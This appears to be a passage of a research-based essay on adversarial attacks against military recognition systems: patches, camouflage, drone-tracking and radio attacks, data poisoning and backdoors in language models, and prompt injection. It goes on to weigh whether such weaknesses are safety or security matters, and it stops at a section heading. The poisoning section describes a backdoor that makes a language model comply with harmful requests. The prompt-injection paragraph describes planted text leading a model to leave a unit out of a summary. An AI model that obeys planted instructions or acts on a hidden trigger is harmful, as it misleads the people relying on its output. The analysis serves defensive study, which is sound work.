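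Shrestha and colleagues also put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match real heights. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated height range, the decal never hid the vehicle. Its only physical success came at a scaled distance shorter than that range. Zero successes in 21 pairs is still compatible with a true success rate as high as 13.3%. The simulated rate they compare it with is 12.1%, so the test cannot show whether printing made any difference.

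An earlier trial with full-size cars gave the attacker better results. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put printed patterns on or around three real cars and filmed them from above, at heights that Woo and Lee (2026) give as about 40 and 60 metres. The detector's average confidence that a car was present fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal value, depending on the car, the light and where the pattern lay. Woo and Lee's paper, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, reprints these results beside new digital tests, so the two papers describe the same field trial. The trial produced more than 7,000 video frames, but it used only three cars and an older detector to which the attackers had white-box access.

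In Woo and Lee's tests, the pattern that worked best in digital images did not work best outdoors. In the digital images, strips laid around the car cut the detector's confidence by 86%, while a sheet on the roof cut it by 73%. On a real street, the roof sheet cut confidence by 66% to 80%, compared with 57% and 25% for the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on an exact position relative to the car, so small errors reduce their effect, while the roof sheet moves with the car.

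They also added artificial snow, rain, fog and changes of brightness to the digital images. This slightly reduced the roof sheet's effect on confidence, from 73% to 64%, but it harmed the detector more. On images without any patch, a standard accuracy score fell from 56 to 34 out of 100. Designing the patches with simulated weather in mind did not make them cut confidence any further. The field trial covered only sun and shade, so the patches were not tested in real snow or rain.

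Part of a patch's effect comes from simply covering the target, so headline figures can overstate the role of its optimised pattern. Woo and Lee also pasted random patterns onto the roofs, which reduced the accuracy score from 56 to 20, while optimised patterns reduced it to 6. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns, but on this measure most of it came from covering the roof with any pattern. Their explanation fits the confidence results better, since the random pattern cut confidence by 29% and the optimised one by 73%. Without a comparison patch, a tester can easily mistake ordinary concealment for a weakness specific to the model.

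Shrestha and colleagues report that Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, concluded that physical patch attacks are substantially harder on overhead object detectors than in the settings of earlier work. The 2026 results mostly agree, at least when the patch is small, the camera is high and the target is a detector.

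### Painting the whole vehicle

Adversarial camouflage that covers a vehicle's whole body stays visible to a low camera, which can't see a roof decal. Researchers usually design such camouflage in a driving simulator and then try it on a toy car. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), a typical example, researchers photographed a simulated car every two degrees around a full circle, from ground level up to 60 degrees above the horizon, and then printed the patterns for 1:24 scale models.

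Reported success is higher for whole-body camouflage than for decals. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports physical success rates of 66% to 73% against three families of models, using a 1:18 scale vehicle. These rates were lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not closely match the real ones. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that camouflage reduced a standard detection score by at least 47% on models the attacker had not seen. Its physical test, which used phone photographs of scale models with the patterns projected onto them, showed a clear drop in detection confidence.

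Scale models are a reasonable test of whether colours and shapes survive printing and a real camera, but they leave out mud, haze and vibration. Parking under a tree or putting a pack on the bonnet would also cover part of the pattern. An army would have to repaint entire vehicles, perhaps repeatedly if its enemy keeps retraining the recogniser. The 66% to 73% figure is therefore better evidence that the method can work than of how often it would work in the field.

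### When a machine acts on its own mistakes

Some of the strongest physical results come from attacks on drones that steer using a model's output. Many camera drones follow a person using a tracking model that draws a box around the person. The drone tries to keep the box at a constant size, so it flies closer when the box shrinks. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the model draw the box too small. The drone then approached until it crashed into the umbrella or was close enough for someone to catch with a net gun.

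Xie and colleagues report that, with white-box access and a drone they had built, they pulled it dangerously close in 100% of trials. They also caused commercial drones to crash or be captured without access to the drones' models, in tests on the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1. These were real flights, although against consumer products. They designed the pattern to make the false box change smoothly from frame to frame, which lets the attack pass defences that look for sudden inconsistencies.

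The conditions favoured the attacker. Xie and colleagues focused on drones that follow a person from within 20 metres, and the target could hold a large pattern up to the camera. Each error also brought the drone closer, which made the pattern larger in its view. An enemy has none of these advantages against a recogniser on a high-flying aircraft, but might have several against a small drone diving at a vehicle.

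Most of these experiments measured whether a pattern could hide a vehicle. Woo and Lee say they aimed to suppress detection, not to produce a different label. To make the turret fire on friendly soldiers, an enemy would have to get a friendly vehicle labelled as hostile, with the pattern placed on or near it. Shrestha and colleagues tried one variant designed to cause any error anywhere in the image, and it raised the share of background mistaken for vehicle only from 0.2% to 0.7%. The published vehicle tests are therefore better evidence about an enemy hiding its own trucks than about an enemy making the turret fire on friendly soldiers. Hiding a vehicle can still lead to unintended deaths, for example if a drone overlooks a civilian car beside its target.

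### What a patch leaves behind

An attacker normally designs an adversarial pattern in advance and uses it while the weapon is operating. An investigator would later find the software unaltered and a log with a wrong label or a missing vehicle, and perhaps a confidence score. In Shrestha and colleagues' examples of missed vehicles, the detector's scores fell from 0.57–0.90 to 0.42–0.49, just low enough for it to discard the detections. Glare or dust could have the same effect, so an investigator could not identify an attack from the score alone.

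The best evidence would be the image, if the weapon keeps it. The investigator could run it through the version of the model the weapon used, digitally replace the suspicious panel with a plain one, and see whether the label changes. This test is impossible if the program has since retrained the model without keeping a copy of the old version. Even a clear result shows only that the pattern caused the error. Someone may have painted it for another reason, such as to mark the vehicle for friendly aircraft.

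### Spoofing, decoys and ordinary camouflage

Many spoofed signals, including false satellite-navigation signals, would deceive any receiver, with or without machine learning. A jammer can record a radar pulse and send it back late, so that the radar displays an aircraft where there is none. Ships and airliners broadcast their identity and position through transponders, and a basic receiver cannot verify what they broadcast. The attacker needs a transmitter within range and knowledge of the signal's format, which is public for most civilian signals. Encryption makes military signals much harder to imitate, but an attacker can sometimes still deceive a receiver by rebroadcasting a genuine signal.

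This sort of spoofing can mislead a learned model that uses the signal, but the weak point is the signal, not the model. If the turret's software held fire whenever a friendly vehicle's reported position was in front of the gun, a false position could remove that protection even if the camera's recogniser were perfect. A second, independent source of position might solve the problem, but more training images would not.

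Other false signals exploit what a particular model has learned. Some drone detectors convert radio signals into pictures and use image-recognition models to find the patterns that each type of drone produces. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, designed an extra radio signal that made the detector miss one type of drone while still reporting others. This signal is an adversarial example sent by radio, so spoofing and adversarial examples overlap.

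The extra signal was tested in an office with the drone 3, 5 and 7 metres from the antenna. Without it, five detection models missed at most 9.6% of the target drone's transmissions. With it, they missed between 71.5% and 100% of them, but at most 18.3% of the transmissions from other drones. In digital tests, the extra signal was designed to average about a tenth of the power of the drone's own signal, and random noise had almost no effect. So the detectors failed because of the extra signal's shape, and an operator watching for heavy interference might see little wrong.

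The attackers did not have the detectors themselves, but they had designed the signal on substitutes of the same five types. The attack was weaker when Gazit and colleagues left the target's type out of the design, and the detectors' digital score for the drone, normally at least 0.90 out of 1, fell only to between 0.33 and 0.64. The method also worked less well for one of the four drone types in the study, which two detectors still scored at about 0.9 under a version of the attack designed on all five substitutes. The drones in the office were switched on but not flying, and 7 metres is far closer than a base would want to detect one, so we don't yet know how the attack would perform outdoors.

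A spoofed signal ends when the transmitter stops, and it may leave no trace except a wrong position or a missing drone in the log. An investigator would want a recording of the raw radio signal, which takes a lot of storage. Without one, the next best evidence is a disagreement with another instrument, such as a motion sensor that shows the vehicle standing still while its satellite position drifts. An attack like the one on the drone detectors would be harder to notice, because a detector that misses one drone but still reports all the others appears to be working.

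Decoys and ordinary camouflage fool people as well as machines. An inflatable tank looks like a tank, and a recogniser that labels it as one has done what its developers trained it to do. Netting hides features that any observer would need. An adversarial pattern, by contrast, may not fool a person, who sees a truck with an odd panel on its roof. Showing the same image to a trained analyst is one practical way to distinguish such a pattern from a decoy or camouflage. If the analyst is fooled too, the problem is what the sensor can reveal, not what the model learned.

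Decoys require the least knowledge, since an attacker can build an inflatable tank without any information about the model. An investigator may later find the decoy still standing in the field. Retraining should also work less well against a decoy than against an optimised pattern, because developers can't easily teach a model to reject something that looks right at the sensor's resolution. A heat sensor or radar may help, because rubber does not emit heat or reflect radar as a warm steel hull does. Convincing decoys could well be a bigger problem than optimised patterns for a program deciding what to address first.

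### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning happens during data collection or training, before the weapon is fielded or later when the program retrains the model. The attacker needs to get examples into the training data but does not necessarily need to see the model. Some poisoning makes the model less accurate. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples teach the model to respond to a trigger, such as a phrase or a visible mark, and to behave normally otherwise. Ordinary acceptance tests are likely to miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

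Shipp and colleagues also described a slower version, against models that keep learning from live data to tell normal from suspicious activity. The attacker makes the activity a little stranger each day, never enough to raise an alarm, until the model treats an intrusion as normal. They complained that research on defences concentrated on the finished model and neglected the rest of the process, from data collection to deployment.

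The most informative recent experiment, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), used language models. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether a fixed number of documents might be enough to poison a model. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

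The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They trained 72 models in all, including repeated runs and some with different amounts of clean text.

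With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, making them produce gibberish after the trigger, but it failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when Souly and colleagues gave existing models further training, including a test in which the amount of clean data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused.

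A military program should not apply the figure of 250 to an image classifier, since Souly and colleagues tested no image models. Their main backdoor also triggered only a simple behavior, and they did not check whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gradually weakened with further training on clean text. Shipp and colleagues had cited earlier evidence that small changes in the training procedure could make a previously successful poison fail.

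The experiment undermines the argument that a large training set dilutes a few bad examples until they are harmless. If image models behave the same way, which is plausible but unproven, a large data set offers little protection. Those running a military program would then have to estimate how many pictures an enemy could insert, and a single dishonest labeller could insert a few hundred.

Gaining access to the training data is the harder part for the enemy. Anyone can publish text on the web that a developer might collect, but a defence contractor may train a recogniser on its own drone footage, which an outsider cannot edit. That protection may be incomplete, because developers often begin with a model already trained on public images. The car detector that Woo and Lee attacked was first trained on a large public collection of everyday photographs and then on overhead pictures. An attacker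 who poisoned the public collection would still need the backdoor to survive the second round of training.

The trigger also has to be visible to the camera, so distance and angle would limit a physical backdoor much as they limit a patch. But the poisoner can choose a trigger large and plain enough to show up from far away, because the poisoner creates the model's weakness, while a patch designer has to find one in a finished model.

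US intelligence agencies considered the danger serious enough to fund a research program on it, TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists test teams from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Sandia National Laboratories, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

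Poisoning corrupts a model before the contractor delivers it, so comparing the delivered file with the one in the weapon may not reveal it. Reading through the parameters would not help either. An investigator would do better to examine the training data, provided the contractor kept them along with a record of who supplied and labelled each item. Shipp and colleagues called attention to this chain of custody in 2020. The investigator would also need a recording of whatever triggered the failure. Otherwise, they would have to search a huge collection without knowing what mark to look for.

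### Hidden instructions for language models

Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which an army might use to summarise intelligence reports or suggest courses of action. The attacker writes instructions into material that the model will read while in use, such as a web page, an intercepted message or a captured document, and needs no access to the model itself. Because the model receives its instructions and this material as one stream of text, it may follow the planted instruction, for example by leaving a particular unit out of a summary. An investigator is more likely to find evidence of prompt injection than of most spoofing, because the planted text remains in the source document and in the system's logs if it keeps them. The attack's success depends on the language model, what it may do without approval, and whether an analyst reads the original document, so it can't be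 estimated from the success rates for patches and radio signals.

### Evidence from war

The experiments on learned models took place in simulators, in laboratories and offices, or outdoors with civilian cars and drones. None took place in combat, and in each the researchers chose the conditions and knew when the attack was happening. The success rates measure how often an attack works under test conditions, not how likely an enemy is to attempt one.

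Much wartime deception works whether or not the enemy uses machine learning. Armies used dummy tanks in the Second World War and still use them, and pilots and ships' crews near the fighting in Ukraine have reported that satellite navigation gave them false positions. These cases show that armies go to considerable trouble to mislead sensors, but not that anyone has exploited a weakness specific to machine learning.

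To confirm a wartime attack on a learned model, someone would have to show that the model made the decisive error and that the enemy caused it by some means other than ordinary concealment or jamming. That normally requires the weapon's recordings and a copy of its model, which the owner will want to keep secret. The attacker also has reason to stay silent, because publicity would encourage the other side to retrain the model. It is unclear whether any public report meets this standard. Because both sides have reasons for secrecy, a lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that no such attack has happened.

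## Is a model that can be fooled a safety hazard, a security weakness or neither?

Suppose testers find, before the turret enters service, that a certain patterned panel makes its recogniser label a friendly truck as enemy armour. No enemy has used the panel, and perhaps none ever will. The program manager still has to give the finding to somebody, and there are four defensible views about who that should be:

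- On the security view, it belongs to the security engineers, because the panel matters only if someone means harm, and security staff have the intelligence about who might.
- On the safety view, it belongs to the safety engineers, because the weakness was in the turret before any attacker appeared.
- On the shared view, the safety engineers own the weakness and the security engineers own the threat.
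- On the deception view, the panel is an ordinary trick of war, like camouflage or jamming. It belongs to the people who judge whether the weapon works in combat (its effectiveness) and whether it and its crew come through (its survivability).

The writers who come closest to these views were mostly discussing commercial software or image classifiers, so their arguments need some adaptation before they apply to a weapon.

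### Does hostile intent settle the matter?

The security view distinguishes an enemy from an accident because an enemy chooses when to show the panel and can keep improving it, whereas the frequency of glare depends on the weather. Judging the danger therefore requires knowing whether the enemy has captured a turret and whether it can copy the model inside. That information comes from intelligence agencies, which the program consults through its security process.

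*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to this view. It reports on a July 2022 workshop of specialists from industry, universities and government. The participants agreed that existing cybersecurity processes were probably broad enough to cover many AI weaknesses, and they saw no need for separate ones for AI.

The same report weakens the argument from intelligence. According to Musser and colleagues, most knowledge of AI weaknesses came from academic research, cybersecurity companies and organisations that attacked their own systems as a test. They add that many cybersecurity teams may lack the machine-learning expertise to notice an attack, and caution against giving them the job without more training and resources. Intelligence may reveal that an enemy has captured a turret, but it will rarely reveal which pattern fools the recogniser,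 so the program has to find that out by testing. Access to intelligence is a good reason for security staff to advise on the finding, but a weaker reason for them to be responsible for it.

Intent is also a poor basis for assigning work in advance, because there is no intent to judge when the testers find the panel. A friendly unit might later paint a similar pattern on its trucks as a badge, and the turret would be just as likely to fire. If the assignment depended on intent, the program would learn whose job it was only after an investigation, and investigators often can't tell a deliberate pattern from an innocent one.

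### Is the weakness a vulnerability?

The security view would be stronger if the recogniser's weakness counted as a vulnerability, the term security specialists use for a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". A login page that admits people without a password clearly violates such a policy, but it is less clear which policy an enemy violates by placing a panel in a field to fool the recogniser.

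Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, suggest that an acceptable error rate could serve as the policy. If the turret's specification allowed one wrong label per thousand friendly trucks, an enemy who could produce wrong labels at will would violate it. They admit that security analysts may find such policies hard to reason about. Another difficulty is that a weapon's acceptable error rate would probably come from the safety engineers or the testers, so the weakness would be a vulnerability only because someone outside security had set a limit.

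Most of the paper by Spring and colleagues considers what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers that security staff use to track flaws in particular products. Their test case was a CERT Coordination Center notice that attackers can force arbitrary wrong answers from classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters during training. They went through the rules for assigning identifiers and concluded that the flaw seemed to deserve one.

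They compared it with floating-point arithmetic, the way computers handle fractions. That arithmetic has known errors, but programmers know how to use it safely, so each product that uses it carelessly gets its own identifier. Nobody knows a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so a single identifier would cover every model trained that way. They scored the flaw at 10.0, the maximum on the usual severity scale, but suspected that the scale was at fault.

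Several of them, and some of the center's analysts, thought such a flaw might fit better as a category of weakness than as an entry for one product. MITRE, the non-profit that leads the CVE program, had already published one such category, CWE-1039, for recognisers that do not adequately detect or handle adversarial inputs.

The label has practical effects. The US government's national database of vulnerabilities lists only flaws with a CVE identifier. When rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in that database. But no supplier owns gradient descent, so none can issue a patch for it. Musser and colleagues point out that fixing even a single model may require expensive retraining, make the model worse on ordinary inputs, or be impossible. They therefore expect some owners to keep running systems with known weaknesses.

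Spring and colleagues consider a trained model fairly clearly a product, which could have its own identifier. A weapons program has an advantage because the contractor who trained the turret's recogniser would be the obvious party to fix it.

It's also unclear which manipulations count as attacks. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone wearing sunglasses, which make facial recognition harder. The person may be trying to evade recognition or may just be shielding their eyes from the sun. Mud on a friendly truck raises the same problem for the turret.

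The panel can reasonably count as a vulnerability under the CERT definition, which does not require a break-in. It can also be a hazard, just as a faulty brake controller that a hacker can trigger is both a vulnerability and a hazard.

### Was the weakness there all along?

The simplest argument for the safety view, that the weakness was in the recogniser before any attacker appeared, is not enough on its own because it also applies to tank armour. A large enough shell can penetrate any tank's armour, yet nobody enters thin armour in the hazard tracking system. The safety view needs a relevant difference between thin armour and a recogniser that a panel can fool. The best candidate is that the recogniser also makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it, while thin armour hurts nobody until someone shoots at it. If the mistakes that an enemy causes are closely related to the ones that happen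 anyway, safety engineers are already dealing with the same problem.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found that one sort of ordinary error, the mistakes a model makes when random noise is added to images, is related to the mistakes an attacker can find. They added the noise by changing every pixel value by a small random amount.

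Their reasoning starts with a linear model, in which the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a wall. Take a clean image that the model labels correctly, and add noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies end up on the wrong side of the wall, the distance from the clean image to the wall is:

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. When the error rate μ is 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the wall is 0.23 away. The noise moves the image much further, by about σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values. For the small colour pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, n is 3,072 and the distance is 5.54. The nearest mistake is therefore more than 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. Random noise is spread over thousands of directions, nearly all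 of them almost parallel to the wall, while an attacker moves the image straight towards it.

Neural networks are not linear, but for most of the test images, the measured distances were close to those this formula predicts. In one example, the model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The noise moved the photograph by about 31 units, but an attacker needed to move it by only 0.189 units to get the same label. The formula had predicted 0.246.

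Adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers, also reduced mistakes under random noise. Training on noisy images made the models moderately harder to attack. Ford and colleagues concluded that researchers studying attacks and those studying image corruption were working on "essentially the same problem in two different ways".

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, linked attacks to the model's correct answers instead of its mistakes. In their terms, a feature is any measurement f(x) of an image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

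average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

average of [the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that meets only the first condition is useful but fragile. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a model will learn fragile features as readily as robust ones.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label for each of a set of ordinary pictures, then altered each picture almost invisibly until a standard model gave it that label. They then trained a fresh model on the altered pictures with the new labels, which looked wrong to a person. The fresh model still got 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right when the new labels were random, and 43.7% when all pictures in a class got the same wrong label. Normal training gave 95.3%, and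 guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%. The tiny alterations must have contained real information about what ordinary pictures show.

If that holds for the turret, its recogniser partly relies on fragile patterns to identify trucks correctly. Its developers would have introduced this weakness by training it for accuracy, before any enemy was involved. Two models trained on similar data may also learn similar fragile patterns, which would explain why an attack designed on one often works on another.

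### Limits of the link with ordinary error

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples could also have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are truly useful features, since the original experiments extracted them only from models trained on labelled examples.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated attacks that use features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular model. For each model they attacked, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting points. An attack that also changed the other four models' answers had probably used a real feature, and one that fooled only the original model was a bug. A sizable share of the weakest attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used features.

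Bugs were also easy to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues made altered images designed not to fool the other models, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured them. The model then labelled about 86% correctly again, but it still mislabelled 95% of ordinary adversarial images after the same changes. All these images were digital, but a panel on a truck has to work from changing angles and in changing light, so bugs are probably less useful to an enemy outdoors.

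They also repeated an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues had tried to remove the fragile features from a training set. Ordinary training on the cleaned set gave a model that got 2.0% of attacked images right, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The cleaned set still contained fragile features, so cleaning the data is not yet a reliable fix.

The basic claim of the safety view stands whether the weakness is a bug or a fragile feature, because both are in the model before the attack. But the difference affects what retraining can achieve. A bug belongs to one set of parameters, so retraining may remove it and introduce others, while a fragile feature is likely to come back each time the model is retrained.

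More seriously, a model can make fewer ordinary errors without becoming harder to attack. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports tests on image models with a bottleneck, a layer that limits how much information can pass through. As the bottleneck widened, accuracy on images with blur, noise or weather effects rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, but resistance to attack stayed low throughout. A test program limited to rain and dust would have measured a large improvement without showing whether the panel could fool the model.

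Fixing one problem can make the other worse. In the tests by Ford and colleagues, an adversarially trained model got 55% of images right under the most severe change of contrast, compared with 85% for a normal model, and it also did much worse in fog. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes earlier evidence that adversarial training makes models perform worse when conditions differ from those in training, although its own results show that adversarial changes help in some circumstances. A security engineer who ordered adversarial training for the turret might therefore make it more likely to shoot the wrong truck in fog.

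Most of this research also concerns tiny changes spread over a whole image rather than a conspicuous panel in one part of it. Spring and colleagues criticise the usual limits on such changes as mathematically convenient but unrealistic, because an attacker who can alter a file at all can usually alter it as much as they like.

Overall, the evidence supports the safety view of where the weakness is, but not the idea that ordinary safety testing will find it or that reducing ordinary errors will remove it.

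### Backdoors and false signals

The argument from ordinary error is weaker for a backdoor, because nobody can learn anything about the trigger from the recogniser's ordinary mistakes. The attacker also creates this weakness rather than finding it already there.

The backdoor is nevertheless a dangerous condition in the delivered turret. Safety engineers would not ignore a loose bolt just because a saboteur had loosened it at the factory. A physical trigger could also appear by accident. If an attacker chose a yellow square so that the camera could see it from far away, a friendly crew might set off the backdoor by tying a yellow tarpaulin to its truck. A careful attacker would choose something rarer, and the chance of an accidental trigger might then be negligible.

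Security engineers are better placed than safety engineers to prevent a backdoor, since they vet suppliers and can demand records of who labelled the data, but the reverse is true of limiting what the turret can do if prevention fails. The safety view covers the backdoor only if that view is based on what the turret might do, rather than on the backdoor's resemblance to ordinary error.

A false satellite-navigation signal that would deceive any receiver is a different case, because the receiver calculates the correct position for the signal it gets. The research on fragile features therefore doesn't apply. But a position can also be wrong without an attack, for example when signals bounce off buildings. If the turret relies on reported positions to spare friendly vehicles, a wrong one is dangerous whether or not an enemy caused it. The dangerous condition is the turret's reliance on a signal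 it cannot check, which belongs in the hazard tracking system even though the recogniser is not involved.

### Dividing the weakness from the threat

The shared view tries to use the strengths of both offices. The closest US government work to this view comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress and the executive branch in March 2021. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) set out the practices behind the commission's recommendations on responsible AI. They divide failures into intentional ones, which malicious actors cause by means such as data poisoning and supply-chain attacks, and unintentional ones. Unintentional failures can result from, among other things, conditions that differ from those in training and "natural adversarial examples",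 which are unaltered inputs that happen to fool a model.

That last item shows how close the two lists are, because the same weakness in the recogniser can lead to either kind of failure. The failure is unintentional if a tree's shadow makes the recogniser mislabel a truck, but intentional if an enemy paints the same shadow on a panel to fool it.

Horvitz and colleagues advise agencies to address both intentional and unintentional failures, and to have teams try to break the system in both ways. The teams should attack creatively and persistently to test for intentional failures, and work through a thorough list of realistic conditions to test for unintentional ones. Horvitz and colleagues also recommend designing the system to monitor its own parts and fall back to a safe, reduced mode when something goes wrong. This fallback helps whatever the cause. But they sort failures by cause, while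 the shared view separates a weakness from the people who might exploit it, and they don't say which office should be responsible for which failures.

One objection is that the weakness and the threat are hard to separate. Spring and colleagues repeat an argument that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before aeroplanes existed. Similarly, a safety engineer can't properly describe the turret's weakness without knowing how large a panel the enemy could deploy, how close they could get and whether they have a copy of the model. Security staff would have to supply those facts to complete the entry.

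Under divided ownership, each office could also wait for the other to act, recreating the gap the division was meant to close. Somebody also has to decide whether to accept a defence against panels that makes the turret perform worse in fog. The shared view seems workable only if one office is responsible when the turret fires on the wrong people and the other has a duty to contribute. The safety office is better suited to hold that responsibility, because its process already requires a named official to accept the risk of a death.

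### Is it just another trick of war?

On the deception view, all this is unnecessary. Armies have always tried to mislead each other, and they counter deception with better sensors, training and tactics. A commander who learns about the panel can keep friendly trucks out of the turret's field of fire the same day, while retraining the model might take months.

David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, rejected this view in an essay for IEEE Spectrum. He accepted that information gathering has always been open to deception, but argued that attacks on models can produce mistakes that seem ridiculous to people. No ordinary deception, he argued, would make an intelligence officer see a turtle as a rifle. Soldiers can learn what a decoy tank looks like, but they can't tell by looking at a panel how the recogniser will classify it.

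Danks also thought attacks on military systems likely, because armies especially want to send machines into areas the enemy controls, where the enemy has time and opportunity to prepare. His main remedy was to keep people involved, since these attacks rarely fool people. This is practical for the turret, whose crew can see that a truck is friendly and cancel the shot if they have time to look. Danks recognised that it would not work where machines sort through more data than people can review.

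The deception view is more convincing for an inflatable tank, which fools the crew as well as the recogniser, or for false signals that deceive any receiver. Even then it has a practical weakness, because people who judge effectiveness mostly look at overall performance, such as how many enemy vehicles the turret hits. A turret could do very well on that measure and still have one rare, predictable way of killing its own side.

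### Three outcomes

The same weakness can have different results, and the choice of label matters more for some than for others:

| Outcome | Security label | Safety label | Deception label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The turret misses enemy armour | Engineers seek countermeasures and an official approves the protection plan | Nobody has to act, unless the turret itself causes harm | Testers report weaker performance and commanders adapt |
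| The turret kills friendly soldiers | The same, with no duty to accept the risk of these deaths | Engineers rate the risk and a named official must accept it beforehand | The same, with no acceptance needed |
| The turret kills civilians | The same, if anyone thinks to include it | The same as for friendly soldiers | The same, but the performance figures may not show it |

Under the shared view, the safety column would apply to the deaths, with security staff supplying the facts about the enemy.

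If a patterned sheet hides enemy armour and the turret holds its fire, the safety process is of little help. The crew may die, but from enemy fire rather than from their own gun. This is a performance failure, and the people who test effectiveness should handle it, with help from security if the enemy is exploiting a stolen model. Most published vehicle attacks aim to hide something, so the best experimental evidence concerns the outcome for which the safety label matters least.

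Only the safety label requires an official to accept the risk of friendly soldiers' deaths before anyone stands in front of the gun. Under the deception label, the soldiers' protection depends on a commander having read the test report and remembering the panel.

The program can't choose the panel based only on how the attack works. A pattern that hides a vehicle causes a missed target if the vehicle is a tank, but it could cause civilian deaths if it is a family car next to the target. Someone has to list the possible outcomes before deciding who is responsible for them.

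Civilians depend on the label more than soldiers do. The weapon's operators have a representative who must agree to a Serious or High risk, but nobody in that process speaks for the passengers of a bus. A turret that destroys the bus may still be rated effective because it hits most of its targets, and survivable because its crew is unharmed. A security engineer may find that nobody stole or altered anything. If the failure is labeled a safety hazard, an official at least has to accept the risk of the passengers' deaths.

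## Can the risk of an attack be put in numbers?

Before an official can accept the risk that a recogniser will be fooled, engineers have to assign that risk a level. If the hazard could kill someone, the level depends only on its probability. Engineers can estimate how often a recogniser makes mistakes when no one is attacking it. To account for attacks, they also need the probability that an enemy will try one, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that.

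### Why past frequency is a poor guide to an enemy

In its guidance, the Department of Defense describes probability as the actual or expected number of mishaps divided by a measure of exposure, such as flight hours, missile firings or years of service. If a type of valve has failed twice in a million hours, it will probably fail about twice in the next million, provided people use it the same way.

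Years of service are a poor measure of a weapon's exposure to attack, because an enemy may leave it alone for twenty years of peace and attack it on the first night of a war. Nobody could have predicted that attack from the peacetime record. The enemy can also wait for a bad moment, such as when damaged aircraft are returning with broken radios and the operators have been awake all night. Ordinary failures coincide with such moments only by chance.

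A successful deception makes another more likely, because the enemy will use it again, possibly against every weapon that carries the same model. Engineers can often treat valve failures in different vehicles as independent, since one doesn't usually make the next more likely, but identical copies of a model share the same weaknesses.

Enemies also adapt. If the defenders retrain the model, the enemy will look for another weakness, and the record of earlier attacks will describe a model and a method no longer in use. The rating can even change the probability of an attack. A program that rates an attack as unlikely may spend nothing on stopping it, which makes the attack more attractive to an enemy who finds out.

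Statistical guarantees for learned models have a similar limitation. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey about aviation software, describe guarantees of this form:

Pr(|r − r̂| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here r is the model's error rate over all possible data, and r̂ is its error rate on a sample. The gap between them is at most ε, except with a small probability δ. The bound ε depends on the size of the sample and the complexity of the model. Such guarantees normally assume that later inputs come from the same source as the sample. An enemy who builds an input to cause a mistake breaks that assumption, so a model could satisfy the guarantee and still fail on every input the enemy chose.

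### An invented air base

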